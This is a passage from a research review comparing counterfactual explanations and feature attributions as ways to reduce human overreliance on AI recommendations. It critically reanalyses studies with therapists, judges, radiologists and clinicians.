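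A counterfactual instead makes the officer imagine this applicant being approved. That can prompt the officer to ask whether €4,000 less debt would really turn a bad borrower into a good one, and whether the €9,000 figure is even correct. Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, hypothesised that such questions would lead people to review AI outputs more analytically. If so, people should catch more wrong recommendations, and overreliance should fall.

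In *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the psychologist Ruth Byrne (2019) argues that some counterfactuals help people understand a system much more than others, and that designers should learn from the ones people create for themselves. Psychologists have found that people more readily imagine changes to events that were unusual, recent or under someone's control. A search for the nearest counterfactual does not account for these tendencies unless a designer builds them in. The argument for counterfactuals is therefore most convincing when they change something the officer might have wondered about anyway.

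### Contrast as persuasion

One of the best objections comes from *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023), which describes contrastive explanation as a way of persuading people to accept a recommendation by presenting the evidence for the system's answer and against the alternatives. A counterfactual shows the officer why the model did not recommend approval, but it gives no reasons to think approval might be right.

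Dorsch and Moll (2024), in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, make a related point about a loan applicant who earns $50,000. A counterfactual might show that the model would have approved the applicant at $60,000, but this doesn't explain why the model also rejected an otherwise similar applicant who earned $55,000. The person reading the explanation can only guess whether that second rejection was reasonable or a sign of bias.

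A defender of counterfactuals can reply that the explanation only has to show the threshold at which the model's decision changes, not identify the mistake. Someone who knows about lending can then judge whether that threshold is sensible. The explanation can also give the officer a reason to disagree. If the applicant is about to pay off €4,000 of debt, for example, the officer knows that this would change the model's answer.

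This reply works when the line is in a strange place or the officer knows something the model doesn't. It works less well when the line looks reasonable but the recommendation is wrong, because the counterfactual may then simply reassure the officer. Byrne's later paper, *Good Explanations in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023), discusses the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to think they understand a system well until they have to explain how it works. A short, intuitive counterfactual could encourage that illusion.

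Miller's account of "why" questions also does not fully cover overreliance. Miller notes that people mostly ask for explanations when something surprises them, but an officer who is about to follow a wrong recommendation may not be surprised. The officer then receives a counterfactual without having asked for an explanation, and only an experiment can show whether it still prompts any thought.

### The case for attributions

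Supporters of attributions start from the officer's task, which is to judge the actual applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished between trusting a model enough to deploy it and trusting a single prediction enough to act on it, and proposed explaining individual predictions to help with the latter.

*Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) gives the example of a doctor using LIME, which lists the symptoms that led the model to its diagnosis. If the list fits the doctor's medical knowledge and experience, the doctor will probably trust the diagnosis. If the model has relied on something irrelevant, the doctor has a reason to reject it.

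The check is quick because it uses knowledge that the decision-maker already has. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) defines intuition as the beliefs and rules of thumb that people draw from prior knowledge, experience and pattern recognition. It treats how people reconcile these intuitions with the AI's information as an important factor in when they override the AI. An attribution gives people something specific to check against their intuition. Fok and Weld mention an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. This would concern a radiologist even if they knew nothing about machine learning.

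A counterfactual, by comparison, describes a case that did not occur. To use it, the officer has to imagine a second applicant who owes €5,000, compare that person with the real applicant, and then judge the real one. The imagined applicant may not be realistic.

Counterfactuals also leave things out. The one in the loan example includes only debt, whereas an attribution would also list income and time in the job. Seeing that list could help the officer notice what is missing from it, such as a letter in the file confirming a promotion next month.

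In theory, a full set of scores could also show how confident the model is. If zero stands for an even chance of repayment, scores that sum to nearly zero mean that the model was close to making the opposite recommendation. An officer who noticed this would know to look more carefully at the case. On this view, attributions help people reject recommendations based on bad reasons, accept those based on good ones, and spend more time on close cases.

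### Checking the wrong thing

The most serious objection is that the officer may check the wrong features, since Fernández-Loría and colleagues found that the features that contribute most to a prediction may not be the ones that affect the decision. An officer might spend an hour confirming a figure near the top of the list that made no difference to the recommendation. Worse, the officer might accept a recommendation because the top features look sensible, when it depended on a feature much lower on the list.

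Supporters of feature attributions can reply that the officer wants to know whether the model's assessment of the applicant is reasonable, not what would reverse its decision. For that purpose, they can argue, the officer should look at the features that shaped the prediction. This reply is more convincing when the officer sees a risk score than when the officer sees only "reject".

Dorsch and Moll raise a different problem, which is that charts of feature scores are "epistemically opaque", meaning that people cannot easily get from the chart to a reason for believing or doubting the prediction. For example, a decision-maker could add up the scores to estimate the model's confidence, but few would think of doing this, and most lack the technical knowledge it takes. A designer could solve this by displaying the confidence directly, but then decision-makers would learn it from that display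 and not from the attribution.

Dorsch and Moll favor combining several kinds of information. They imagine two hikers at a fork in a mountain trail. One knows the terrain, and the other knows how to use the navigation equipment. If they disagree about the path, the first will want to know why the second recommends it, how that advice would change if circumstances were different, and how confident the second is. Dorsch and Moll think an AI system should provide the same three things.

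In the loan example, the system might recommend rejection with 80% confidence because of the applicant's debts, and add that it would recommend approval with 60% confidence if the debts were €5,000. This kind of explanation seems natural in the hikers example, but the first hiker can ask follow-up questions and look down the path, while the loan officer gets a fixed display and cannot check in advance whether the applicant will repay.

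### The case that the choice matters little

Fok and Weld centre their argument on this limitation. A person and an AI achieve complementary performance when they do better together than either would alone. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation contributes to this only to the extent that it lets the person verify whether the AI's recommendation is correct.

In their main example, an AI has to determine whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit, and it explains a "yes" by drawing the path. Without the drawing, a person would have to trust the AI, ignore it or solve the maze themselves. The drawing lets them check the answer by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall, which can be much quicker than finding a path.

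Fok and Weld compare this with NP-complete problems in computer science. It may take an enormous amount of computation to find out whether every point in a network can be given one of three colours so that no two connected points match, but checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each connection.

An AI can be useful under these conditions even if it is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right 10% of the time. Avery is right 80% of the time when working alone, and Blake 50%. If the explanations let both of them recognise every correct answer from the AI, they can accept those answers and do the rest themselves:

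Avery: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%

Blake: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 55%

Both do better than they would alone, and far better than the AI.

The same type of explanation can let people verify an AI's answer in one task but not in another. Suppose someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and an AI answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. The reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. But if an AI labels a film review as positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects, the rest of the review may still say that the film was terrible. To check the label, the reader has to read the whole review, which the AI was supposed to make unnecessary.

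Loan decisions are more like the film review, but harder in one respect, because the whole review is available to read, while nothing in an application can show whether the applicant will repay. Fok and Weld point out that two applicants with identical records can receive the same recommendation, and then one repays and the other defaults. No explanation based on those records could tell the two apart.

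Attributions can still expose a serious flaw, as in the lung scan example. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps. An AI can be wrong for a believable reason, and then nothing in the explanation looks suspicious. It can also be right for a bad reason, and a person who notices the bad reason may reject a correct answer. Even if the person avoids that mistake, they still have to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation has saved them no time.

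They also think it matters little, for a single decision, whether an explanation accurately reflects the model's reasoning. An inaccurate explanation is still useful if it lets someone check the AI's answer, and a perfectly accurate one may not help them do that. If they are right, much of the technical debate about SHAP and its rivals has little bearing on the loan officer's decision.

Counterfactuals are not among Fok and Weld's main examples or the 29 combinations of study and task they review, which cover feature importance, written rationales, similar examples and a few other types of explanation. But their argument is easy to extend to counterfactuals. The officer can test "with debts of €5,000, the model would have recommended approval" by entering €5,000 and running the model again. This would verify the explanation but not the recommendation.

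### Other ways to decide when to rely on the AI

If explanations rarely reveal whether a recommendation is correct, people need other ways to decide when to follow it. Fok and Weld say that people should follow the AI when they can expect it to do better than they would, which they call "strategy-graded" reliance. This standard is close to the benchmark of Guo and colleagues.

That expectation can come from several kinds of information. The simplest is the AI's past accuracy, but a person who uses only this will either always follow the AI or never follow it. Details of the case can help too. Experienced photographers know that automatic exposure often fails in snow, so they override it there and leave it on elsewhere. The recommendation itself can also help. If the loan model almost never approves someone who later defaults but often rejects people who would have repaid, the officer can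 accept its approvals and focus on its rejections. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation rarely adds much to these cues unless it makes the answer easier to verify.

Fok and Weld's theory arguably leaves more room for differences between explanations than this suggests. They accept that verification is a matter of degree, and expect that even a drawing of 90% of the path through a maze would help, because it makes checking easier. An attribution and a counterfactual could reduce the effort of checking by different amounts, and the better one might depend on the kind of mistake. A counterfactual showing that a tiny change in debt would reverse the decision would draw attention to a possible typing error. An attribution would be more useful for spotting that the model had relied on something irrelevant.

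The sceptics' best answer is that these are special cases. Most wrong loan recommendations probably come from ordinary records of people who turn out to be unusual, not from typing errors or absurd rules. Neither explanation would flag those cases, so any advantage of one over the other should be small. This claim is weaker than saying that explanations make no difference, but it is easier to defend, and it allows for larger differences in tasks where the mistakes are easy to see.

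### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Miller (2023) takes the scepticism in another direction, asking the reader to imagine two friends with good judgment, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always says what to do, even when unsure, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and offers evidence for and against it. Prudence does the same for any other option you suggest, but never gives you an answer.

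Miller argues that an AI system that makes a recommendation and explains it is like Bluster, whether the explanation is an attribution or a counterfactual. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, calls this approach "recommend and defend". Miller proposes designing systems more like Prudence and calls this alternative "evaluative AI".

The argument rests on an account of how people make decisions. They come up with possible explanations for what they observe, look for evidence for and against each one, and settle on the most plausible, as a doctor does with a patient's symptoms. But when an AI gives a diagnosis and an explanation, the doctor also has to work out why the AI gave that diagnosis. Miller thinks this second task distracts from the first and encourages people to fixate on one answer. Good decision-makers also look for evidence against their preferred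 answer, and a system that justifies its own recommendation does little to help them find it.

Miller illustrates the alternative with a sketch of a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. The tool highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses without choosing between them. The doctor selects one, basal cell carcinoma. The tool shows that the lesion's colour, its scarring, its location on the back and the fact that it sometimes bleeds all support this diagnosis. Its asymmetrical shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then look at the other diagnoses in the same way.

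Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a system along these lines using a measure called weight of evidence. The measure compares how likely a piece of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true with how likely it would be if the hypothesis were false:

weight of evidence = log [ P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence | not hypothesis) ]

Suppose 30% of borrowers who default have missed a payment before, compared with 10% of those who repay. A missed payment is then three times as likely under the hypothesis of default as under the hypothesis of repayment, so its weight is positive for default and equally negative for repayment. The officer could look up the evidence for either hypothesis without seeing a recommendation.

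A designer can also keep the recommendation and add the case against it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an assistant that gives reasons why it might be wrong, but only when the user reports high trust, with a threshold of 8 out of 10. Another option is cognitive forcing, such as delaying the recommendation. Miller regards this as an improvement but compares it to Bluster pausing before speaking, because the system still explains only its own answer.

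Miller sees a "very real" risk that people who pay little attention to recommendations and explanations will also pay little attention to evidence. Miller argues, however, that people will engage more when they choose which options to explore and when the tool follows the way they already think. This is plausible but hard to establish by argument.

Evaluative AI also takes more effort to use than recommendations, so Miller expects decision-makers to like it less. Miller does report that all but three people in an audience of more than 100 preferred Prudence when they heard about the two friends. Miller recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, when people are accountable for the result and have time to think. That might include a specialist deciding on a treatment, but it would not include a loan officer with sixty applications to finish by the end of the day.

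Fok and Weld's problem also partly applies to this approach. The officer is less likely to fixate on one answer, but the evidence still comes from a model, and the officer cannot independently check whether the model has weighted it correctly.

Miller would keep attributions and counterfactuals. Feature importance and contrastive explanations could both supply evidence about whichever option the person is considering. On this view, choosing between them matters less than deciding whether the system should recommend anything.

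### Where the views part

Experiments can settle much of this disagreement. The case for counterfactuals depends on whether they make people scrutinise a recommendation. A fall in overreliance would be evidence of such scrutiny only if people also kept accepting correct recommendations.

Supporters of attributions expect them to produce more accurate decisions and better-calibrated trust, especially among people who know the subject well enough to notice a bad reason. The experiment in Wang and Yin's *Are Explanations Helpful?* (2021) offers some support for attributions. Wang and Yin treat understanding the model, recognising its uncertainty and calibrating trust as separate goals, so an explanation could achieve one without the others.

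Supporters of both kinds of explanation generally assume that people who understand a model better will use it better. Fok and Weld doubt this for individual decisions, although they accept that understanding may help people debug or audit a model. Researchers can test the assumption by measuring how well people predict the model's output and checking whether the people who predict it best are also best at knowing when to follow it.

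If the sceptics are right, switching from one explanation to the other should change decisions less than changing the task, the accuracy of the advice or when people see it. Their view allows for a small but consistent advantage for one explanation, but a large advantage across many ordinary tasks would count against it.

Finally, counterfactuals might have produced poor results because the ones tested were poorly designed. Supporters can use Byrne's condition to argue this, but the argument is only convincing if better counterfactuals lead to better decisions. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tests one possible improvement by comparing counterfactuals that give a single value with those that give a range.

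## Whether counterfactuals make people question wrong recommendations

Supporters of counterfactuals expect them to make people question a recommendation before following it. Lee and Chew tested this in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (2023) with seven therapists and ten university students. The therapists had worked in stroke rehabilitation for an average of almost 13 years, and the students had no experience of it.

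### The stroke experiment

Participants watched videos of stroke survivors lifting a hand to the mouth as if to drink, and gave each movement two scores from 0 to 2. The first was for range of motion, where 2 meant that the hand reached the mouth and 0 meant that it barely moved. The second was for compensation, which means using joints that the movement doesn't need, such as by leaning the trunk backwards. Lee and Chew treated an expert therapist's existing scores as the correct answers.

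Participants first scored a movement from the video alone, then saw the AI's score with an explanation and could change their answer. In one condition, the explanation was a chart that compared the patient's affected and unaffected sides on the three features with the highest SHAP scores, such as the maximum shoulder angle. In the other, participants saw the same chart plus written counterfactuals from DiCE. In one example, the AI's score would drop from 2 to 0 if two joint measurements fell to 0.65 and 0.19.

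Lee and Chew let DiCE change only SHAP's top three features. The counterfactuals could therefore show how far those features had to change before the AI gave a different score, but could not draw attention to a decisive feature outside the top three, the kind of feature Fernández-Loría and colleagues worried about.

All 17 participants used both versions, in random order, and made eight assessments with each. The AI was right in three of the eight cases and wrong in five. That gave 136 decisions per version, 51 when the AI was right and 85 when it was wrong.

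Wrong AI outputs made people's assessments worse with or without counterfactuals. Lee and Chew measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 here and penalises both false alarms and misses. With features alone, therapists scored 8.6 points lower than they did unaided, and laypeople scored 18.0 points lower. With counterfactuals added, the drops were 2.8 and 14.0 points.

Larger studies have also found that laypeople are easier to mislead than experts. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool for skin conditions. Persuasive explanations made laypeople more likely to trust the AI whether or not it was right, but the effect was much weaker among people with clinical training. A language model wrote those explanations, so the experiment is evidence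 for the gap between experts and laypeople but not for the benefit of counterfactuals.

Decisions also took longer with counterfactuals, averaging 75 seconds compared with 57 seconds with features alone. Participants rated the version with counterfactuals as less useful, more frustrating and more work, although they split evenly on which version they preferred. One therapist found the chart "faster to read", while another valued the counterfactuals as "a second view to help assessment".

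### What the 21% figure measures

Lee and Chew's headline result is that counterfactuals reduced overreliance by 21%, and Lee (2023) repeats this figure in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. But the figure is based on correct decisions: participants made 29 more with counterfactuals, which is 21% of the 136 decisions in that condition. In 51 of those 136 decisions, the AI was right, so overreliance was impossible.

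The 29 is also a net figure. Participants agreed with 39 fewer wrong outputs, which would have produced 39 more correct decisions, but they also agreed with 10 fewer right ones. Separating the two effects gives a different picture for therapists and laypeople:

| | Therapists | Laypeople | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in agreement with wrong outputs | 11 of 35 (31 points) | 28 of 50 (56 points) | 39 of 85 (46 points) |
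| Fall in agreement with right outputs | 6 of 21 (29 points) | 4 of 30 (13 points) | 10 of 51 (20 points) |
| Net gain in correct decisions | 5 of 56 | 24 of 80 | 29 of 136 |
| AI accuracy at which the gain disappears | 52% | 81% | 70% |

The percentage-point falls and the last row were calculated for this report from Lee and Chew's counts, and do not appear in their paper. The counts come from only 17 people.

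The therapists' agreement with wrong outputs fell by 46 percentage points, more than the headline suggests. But their agreement with right outputs fell almost as much. They seem to have become more sceptical of the AI in general, much like the people who saw explanation B in the earlier example of 100 cases. If they had rejected one more right output, their agreement with right outputs would have fallen more than their agreement with wrong ones.

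Laypeople were more selective than the therapists. This is surprising because the case for counterfactuals relies on people's knowledge of the subject, which should have made the therapists better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

The last row of the table shows how much the net gain depended on the AI being wrong so often. If the falls in agreement stayed the same at every level of AI accuracy, the gain would disappear at:

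AI accuracy = fall for wrong outputs / (fall for wrong outputs + fall for right outputs)

For everyone combined, this is 46 / (46 + 20), or about 70%. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the same falls would prevent between 4 and 5 mistakes per 100 decisions and cause between 17 and 18 new ones.

The stroke model was usually much better than the eight cases suggest. In Lee and Chew's tests, it had an F1 score of 93 for range of motion and 79 for compensation. F1 is not the same as accuracy, but these scores suggest that the model's accuracy in a therapist's everyday work would be well above the 52% threshold. However, people might react differently to a system that was usually right, which would change the thresholds.

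### Rejecting a wrong score and finding the right one

Lee and Chew count every rejection of a wrong output as a correct decision, but on a scale from 0 to 2, a participant who rejects a wrong output can still be wrong. If the AI gives a movement 2 and the correct score is 1, a participant who answers 0 has rejected the AI's score but also given an incorrect one.

Other results suggest this may have happened often. Laypeople agreed with 28 fewer of the 50 wrong outputs when they saw counterfactuals. If they had replaced all 28 with the correct score, their accuracy on the 50 cases would have been 56 percentage points higher. Yet the counterfactuals reduced their F1 loss by only 4 points.

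Lee and Chew also measured how much participants agreed with one another. When the AI was wrong and people saw only features, agreement rose by 1.4 points among therapists and 8.0 among laypeople, perhaps because the AI led them to the same mistake. With counterfactuals, agreement fell by 7.9 points among therapists and 15.25 among laypeople. This suggests that the counterfactuals did not lead people to the correct score, because their answers should then have become more alike.

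The counts may also partly reflect disagreements that existed before anyone saw the AI's output. Lee and Chew selected cases for each condition. If laypeople already disagreed with the AI more often on the cases in the counterfactual condition, the counts would show less agreement there even if no explanation changed anyone's mind. The F1 losses are less susceptible to this problem because they are measured from people's first answers.

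The F1 losses are therefore probably a better measure of the counterfactuals' effect. They show a smaller benefit, with an improvement of 5.8 points for therapists and 4.0 for laypeople, whereas the table suggests that laypeople benefited far more. The table's thresholds are thus best read as a warning that the result may not hold with a better AI, rather than as estimates for designing a system.

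Schemmer and colleagues' measure of relative self-reliance would help settle the matter, and Lee and Chew collected the first answers needed to calculate it.

### Lower trust in an unusually bad AI

After using each version, participants rated how much they could trust the system from 0 to 100. The average was 73.78 with features alone and 45.20 with counterfactuals. The AI was right in 37.5% of cases, so Lee and Chew suggest that counterfactuals may help people judge how accurate a system is. One therapist thought the version with features alone "is more accurate", although both versions made the same number of mistakes.

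However, the question was about trust, not accuracy. Someone who gives a system 45 out of 100 for trust may not think it is right 45% of the time. For example, a therapist might want an AI to be right in nine cases out of ten before trusting it at all.

Even if we treat the ratings as estimates of accuracy, the comparison favours any explanation that lowers trust, because the AI was so inaccurate. The midpoint between the two ratings is about 59.5. If the AI had been right more often than that, the rating of 73.78 would have been closer to its actual accuracy. The experiment would need a second group using a good AI to show whether counterfactuals make trust more accurate or only reduce it.

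### Other possible causes

The experiment compared features with features plus counterfactuals, so people in the second condition had more information. Lee and Chew chose this design because they wanted the counterfactuals to stop therapists from confirming their assessments too early. Earlier research had found that therapists liked to use features for that confirmation. The experiment therefore tested adding counterfactuals to an attribution, and it can't show what would happen if a designer replaced one with the other.

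The study also had no condition that showed the recommendation without an explanation. Perhaps the chart of features made people more willing to accept the AI's mistakes, and the counterfactuals only reversed some of that effect. In that case, showing the score with no explanation could have worked just as well and saved time.

The extra 18 seconds could have made a difference on their own, because people who spend a third longer on a decision may notice more in the video, whatever they are reading. Lee and Chew regard the counterfactuals as a form of cognitive forcing, which would mean they work partly by slowing people down. But a designer would still want to know whether a short delay or a checklist would have the same effect. An experiment could test this by giving the comparison group other text that takes just as long to read.

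Confusion is another possible cause. Two therapists remarked that the written counterfactuals could be "more confusing" and take more effort. Someone who cannot make sense of an explanation may ignore the AI, which would reduce agreement with both right and wrong outputs. The therapists' results fit confusion about as well as they fit careful analysis. The format may also have affected how people responded, since the features appeared as a chart and the counterfactuals as text.

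Finally, "right" and "wrong" depended on the judgement of one therapist. Lee and Chew acknowledge that clinicians often disagree. Some of the therapists who "rejected a right output" may have reasonably disagreed with the person who scored the videos.

Despite these limits, the improvement on wrong outputs was in the predicted direction for both groups, and the AI's mistakes came from a real model, whereas many earlier studies simulated theirs. But the experiment supports only the claim that adding counterfactuals to features made a small group of people less willing to accept the outputs of an AI that was usually wrong, which is narrower than the claim in the paper's abstract.

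### Eight judges

Judges often have to consider what would have happened otherwise, so they might seem well suited to counterfactuals. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) showed counterfactuals to eight sitting US state judges with an average of 16 years' service. The judges decided whether to release invented defendants before trial and, if so, under what conditions.

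All eight came from districts that already used the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points system based on the defendant's age, the current charge and seven measures of criminal history. It scores the risk that the defendant will miss a hearing and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6. A second step converts the scores into a recommendation, which in this study ranged from A (least restrictive) to F (most restrictive).

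Each judge first made a decision with the recommendation on the screen, thinking aloud throughout. The judge then saw a list of single changes to the defendant's record that would have led to a different recommendation, such as one missed hearing instead of two. Some changes would have made the recommendation stricter and others more lenient. After seeing the list, the judge could revise the decision.

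Yacoby and colleagues hoped the counterfactuals would show how sensitive the system was. If one old conviction made the difference between high and low risk, a judge might ask what the conviction was for. If many small changes altered the recommendation, a judge might give it less weight.

Instead, the judges read the changes as new facts. One thought the defendant's record now contained a single missed hearing. Others wanted to know what crime a pending charge involved, although the charge was hypothetical. Lists that included changes for both a better and a worse record especially confused the judges, because a real defendant could not have both at once.

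A judge who misreads a counterfactual this way might detain someone because of a conviction that existed only in the counterfactual. Yacoby and colleagues think this would probably violate the defendant's right to due process.

When the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges disregarded them. One asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" Another expected to make the same decision and be "more firmly convinced I was right", the opposite of what a supporter of counterfactuals would hope for.

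The first four judges had received a tutorial and answered comprehension questions, but nobody had advised them on how to use the counterfactuals. For the other four, Yacoby and colleagues added a live presentation that suggested ways to use them. For example, a judge who saw that a defendant's age had affected the recommendation could consider whether age should matter in that case and adjust for it. Nearly all of these judges could then explain correctly what a counterfactual was. They still misread or ignored the counterfactuals in the actual cases, and changed none of their decisions because of them.

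One judge did describe possible uses for counterfactuals. If a single change moved the recommendation by several steps, this judge would question "the underlying math" and might change the original decision. The judge could also imagine using a counterfactual in court when a defendant had missed hearings years ago but had since completed treatment, to see what the system would recommend without the old record.

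In both examples, the judge has a particular doubt and uses the counterfactual to investigate it. Yacoby and colleagues therefore suggest letting judges ask the system about changes they choose themselves, instead of giving them a long list they did not request.

### How far the judges' result reaches

The study could not show whether ignoring the counterfactuals led to better or worse decisions, because the defendants were invented and there was no outcome to compare with the recommendation. The judges were also not shown feature attributions, which they might have ignored as well.

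There may have been little overreliance to reduce. Several judges said they paid more attention to the charge and the defendant's record than to the risk scores, and one claimed never to look at the recommendations in court. Others deferred to the system in some cases, for consistency or because a score was extremely high or low. One judge had understood from training that judges should follow the system so that researchers could evaluate it. Yacoby and colleagues warn that people often underestimate how much an algorithm influences them, so the judges may have relied on it more than they thought.

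The timing also made a change of mind less likely. The judges had seen the recommendation and explained their decision aloud before the counterfactuals appeared. In the stroke experiment, people saw the counterfactuals together with the AI's score, so they could affect people's first reaction to the score.

### Does legal training explain it?

Yacoby and colleagues think the judges struggled because of their legal training. Law students learn to ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted more carefully, which means imagining the same person doing something different. The counterfactuals in the study changed a defendant's age or criminal history, which the defendant could no longer do anything about. These may have seemed to a judge like questions about a different person, whose case was not before the court.

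The stroke result partly fits this explanation. Therapists and students have no legal training, and their decisions did change when they saw counterfactuals. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, and at least two of these differences could explain the results equally well.

One difference is the task. Participants in the stroke study and the AI were both trying to describe a movement. A counterfactual about the elbow's range concerned something visible in the video, so participants could look again and judge whether the elbow had really moved that far. The judges could not learn more about a defendant's missed hearings by rereading the record. They were also deciding what to do with a person, and many people without legal training would feel that such a decision should depend on what the person has actually done.

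The studies also measured people's responses differently. Yacoby and colleagues listened to the judges think aloud, so they noticed the misreadings. Lee and Chew counted answers and timed decisions. If a therapist had taken "elbow flexion should be reduced" as a correction to the AI's measurement, they might have lowered the score, and this would have counted as independent judgement. A misunderstanding like the judges' could have produced part of the effect in the stroke experiment.

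Research on clinicians also counts against the idea that legal training is the main cause. A 2024 systematic review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, describes interviews with 16 people who prescribed or checked cancer drugs and who were shown five kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals. Some skipped the explanations because they found them redundant, complicated or irrelevant, or because reading them would delay the decision. Others misunderstood them or used them only to confirm what they already thought.

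Legal training may still explain the particular form of the judges' confusion and why all eight reacted so similarly. Researchers could test this hypothesis by giving the same cases and counterfactuals to people who work with defendants but have not studied law, such as probation officers.

### Radiologists and prescribers

An experiment with chest X-rays compares counterfactuals and attributions more clearly. In *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021) asked two radiologists to judge 240 images in which a neural network had detected a problem such as a mass or a collapsed lung. Half of the detections were false positives. The radiologists saw each image twice and rated their confidence in the model's prediction from 1 to 5.

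On one viewing, they saw three attribution maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected the prediction, and on the other they saw a counterfactual, a short looping video that gradually altered the X-ray to remove whatever the model had used to detect the problem. A heatmap showed where the video changed the X-ray.

If counterfactuals encouraged scrutiny, confidence should have fallen for the false positives, as Cohen, Brooks and colleagues had expected. It rose by 0.04 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For correct detections, it rose by 0.15 points, which was statistically significant but small. The researchers saw the result for false positives as a warning about overconfidence.

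The radiologists found the counterfactuals more intuitive and felt more confident that the model was using the right feature. This supports the concern that a counterfactual can reassure people about a recommendation. The stroke experiment found the opposite effect on trust, and researchers disagree about which effect they want. *GANterfactual* (2022), a study of X-ray explanations for medical non-experts, set out to show that counterfactual images would raise trust in the AI compared with attribution maps.

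The results were better for some problems than others. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a shorter account of the same experiment, highlights the results for masses. Confidence rose by 0.25 for correct detections and fell by 0.15 for false ones. The model sometimes mistook an implanted drug-delivery port for a mass. In the counterfactual video, the port shrank, so a radiologist could see at once that it had caused the error.

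Fok and Weld's argument about verification fits this example well. The radiologist knows what a port looks like and can see it in the image, so they can use the explanation to check the answer quickly. However, masses were one of the two problems, out of six, with the most encouraging results. With only two radiologists, the difference may not replicate. An attribution map that clearly highlighted the port might also have revealed the mistake.

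In *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2022) report a larger experiment with 41 medical practitioners who regularly used decision-support systems. It tested four kinds of explanation: counterfactuals, similar past examples, accounts of the individual recommendation, and accounts of the model as a whole. According to Lu's *Clinical decision support*, participants opened a patient's profile, saw whether the AI would confirm or reject the prescription, and made their own decision. Some of the AI's recommendations were wrong.

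According to the 2024 review, participants found counterfactuals and examples easier to understand than the other two kinds. Explanations made them more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations but did not help them identify the wrong ones. Unlike the judges, these practitioners seem to have had little trouble understanding the counterfactuals, so understanding an explanation may not be enough to make people question a recommendation.

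### Clinicians' ratings in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies with clinicians have mostly measured which explanations they value. In the largest of these comparisons, *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians five hospital patients whom a model had identified as likely to die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For each patient, the clinicians saw an attribution, a counterfactual and a rule that was sufficient for the prediction, in random order.

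After each explanation, clinicians rated their agreement, from −2 to +2, with statements such as "the explanation increased my trust in the model". Attributions averaged 0.54 for trust and counterfactuals 0.37. Clinicians also felt that attributions gave them a better understanding of the model. When they rated each type again at the end of the survey, attributions still had the highest averages for trust and understanding, but the differences were no longer statistically significant.

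Brown and colleagues also measured behaviour. The clinicians listed the five features they considered most important for a patient's risk, and could change the list after each explanation. They changed an average of 0.81 features after an attribution and 0.54 after a counterfactual. But the attributions displayed five to seven features and the counterfactuals three to five, so the attributions had more opportunities to affect the list. In the stroke experiment, by contrast, the counterfactual condition had more information.

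All five patients were meant to look high-risk, and an expert clinician had checked that they did, so the clinicians had no clearly wrong alert to reject. Higher trust could help when the model is right and cause problems when it is wrong, but this experiment covers only the first situation. Nearly half of the clinicians wanted to see several types of explanation together, and most of those wanted both attributions and counterfactuals included.

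Smaller studies have found similar preferences. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) turned attributions and counterfactuals into written arguments about why a patient had lost consciousness. Experienced physicians rated the arguments based on attributions as more plausible and easier to understand. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) describes interviews in which clinicians prioritized feature-importance scores because they could interpret them at a glance.

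In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten cardiologists and internal medicine physicians rated explanations of a model that predicted patients' risk. A chart of SHAP scores for the whole model averaged 4.5 out of 5, counterfactuals 4.2 and LIME 3.1. Counterfactuals were described as offering "actionable guidance for patient counseling", for example by showing how much a lower cholesterol level would reduce the predicted risk.

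A doctor can use a counterfactual explanation to advise a patient on what to change without considering whether the prediction is right. Giving such advice is close to the purpose Wachter and colleagues intended for counterfactuals. The advice may also be bad, because a change that lowers the predicted risk won't necessarily lower the patient's actual risk.

None of these 2025 and 2026 studies measured whether clinicians followed fewer wrong recommendations when they saw counterfactuals. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarizes research on clinical explanations and concludes that almost all types affect how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. This gives little reason to assume that counterfactuals would lead clinicians to follow fewer wrong recommendations.

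### Seeing a challenge every time

Lee and Chew's participants assessed only eight cases with counterfactuals. A therapist who saw counterfactuals with every patient might soon stop reading them, as some of the cancer-drug prescribers did with explanations they found redundant.

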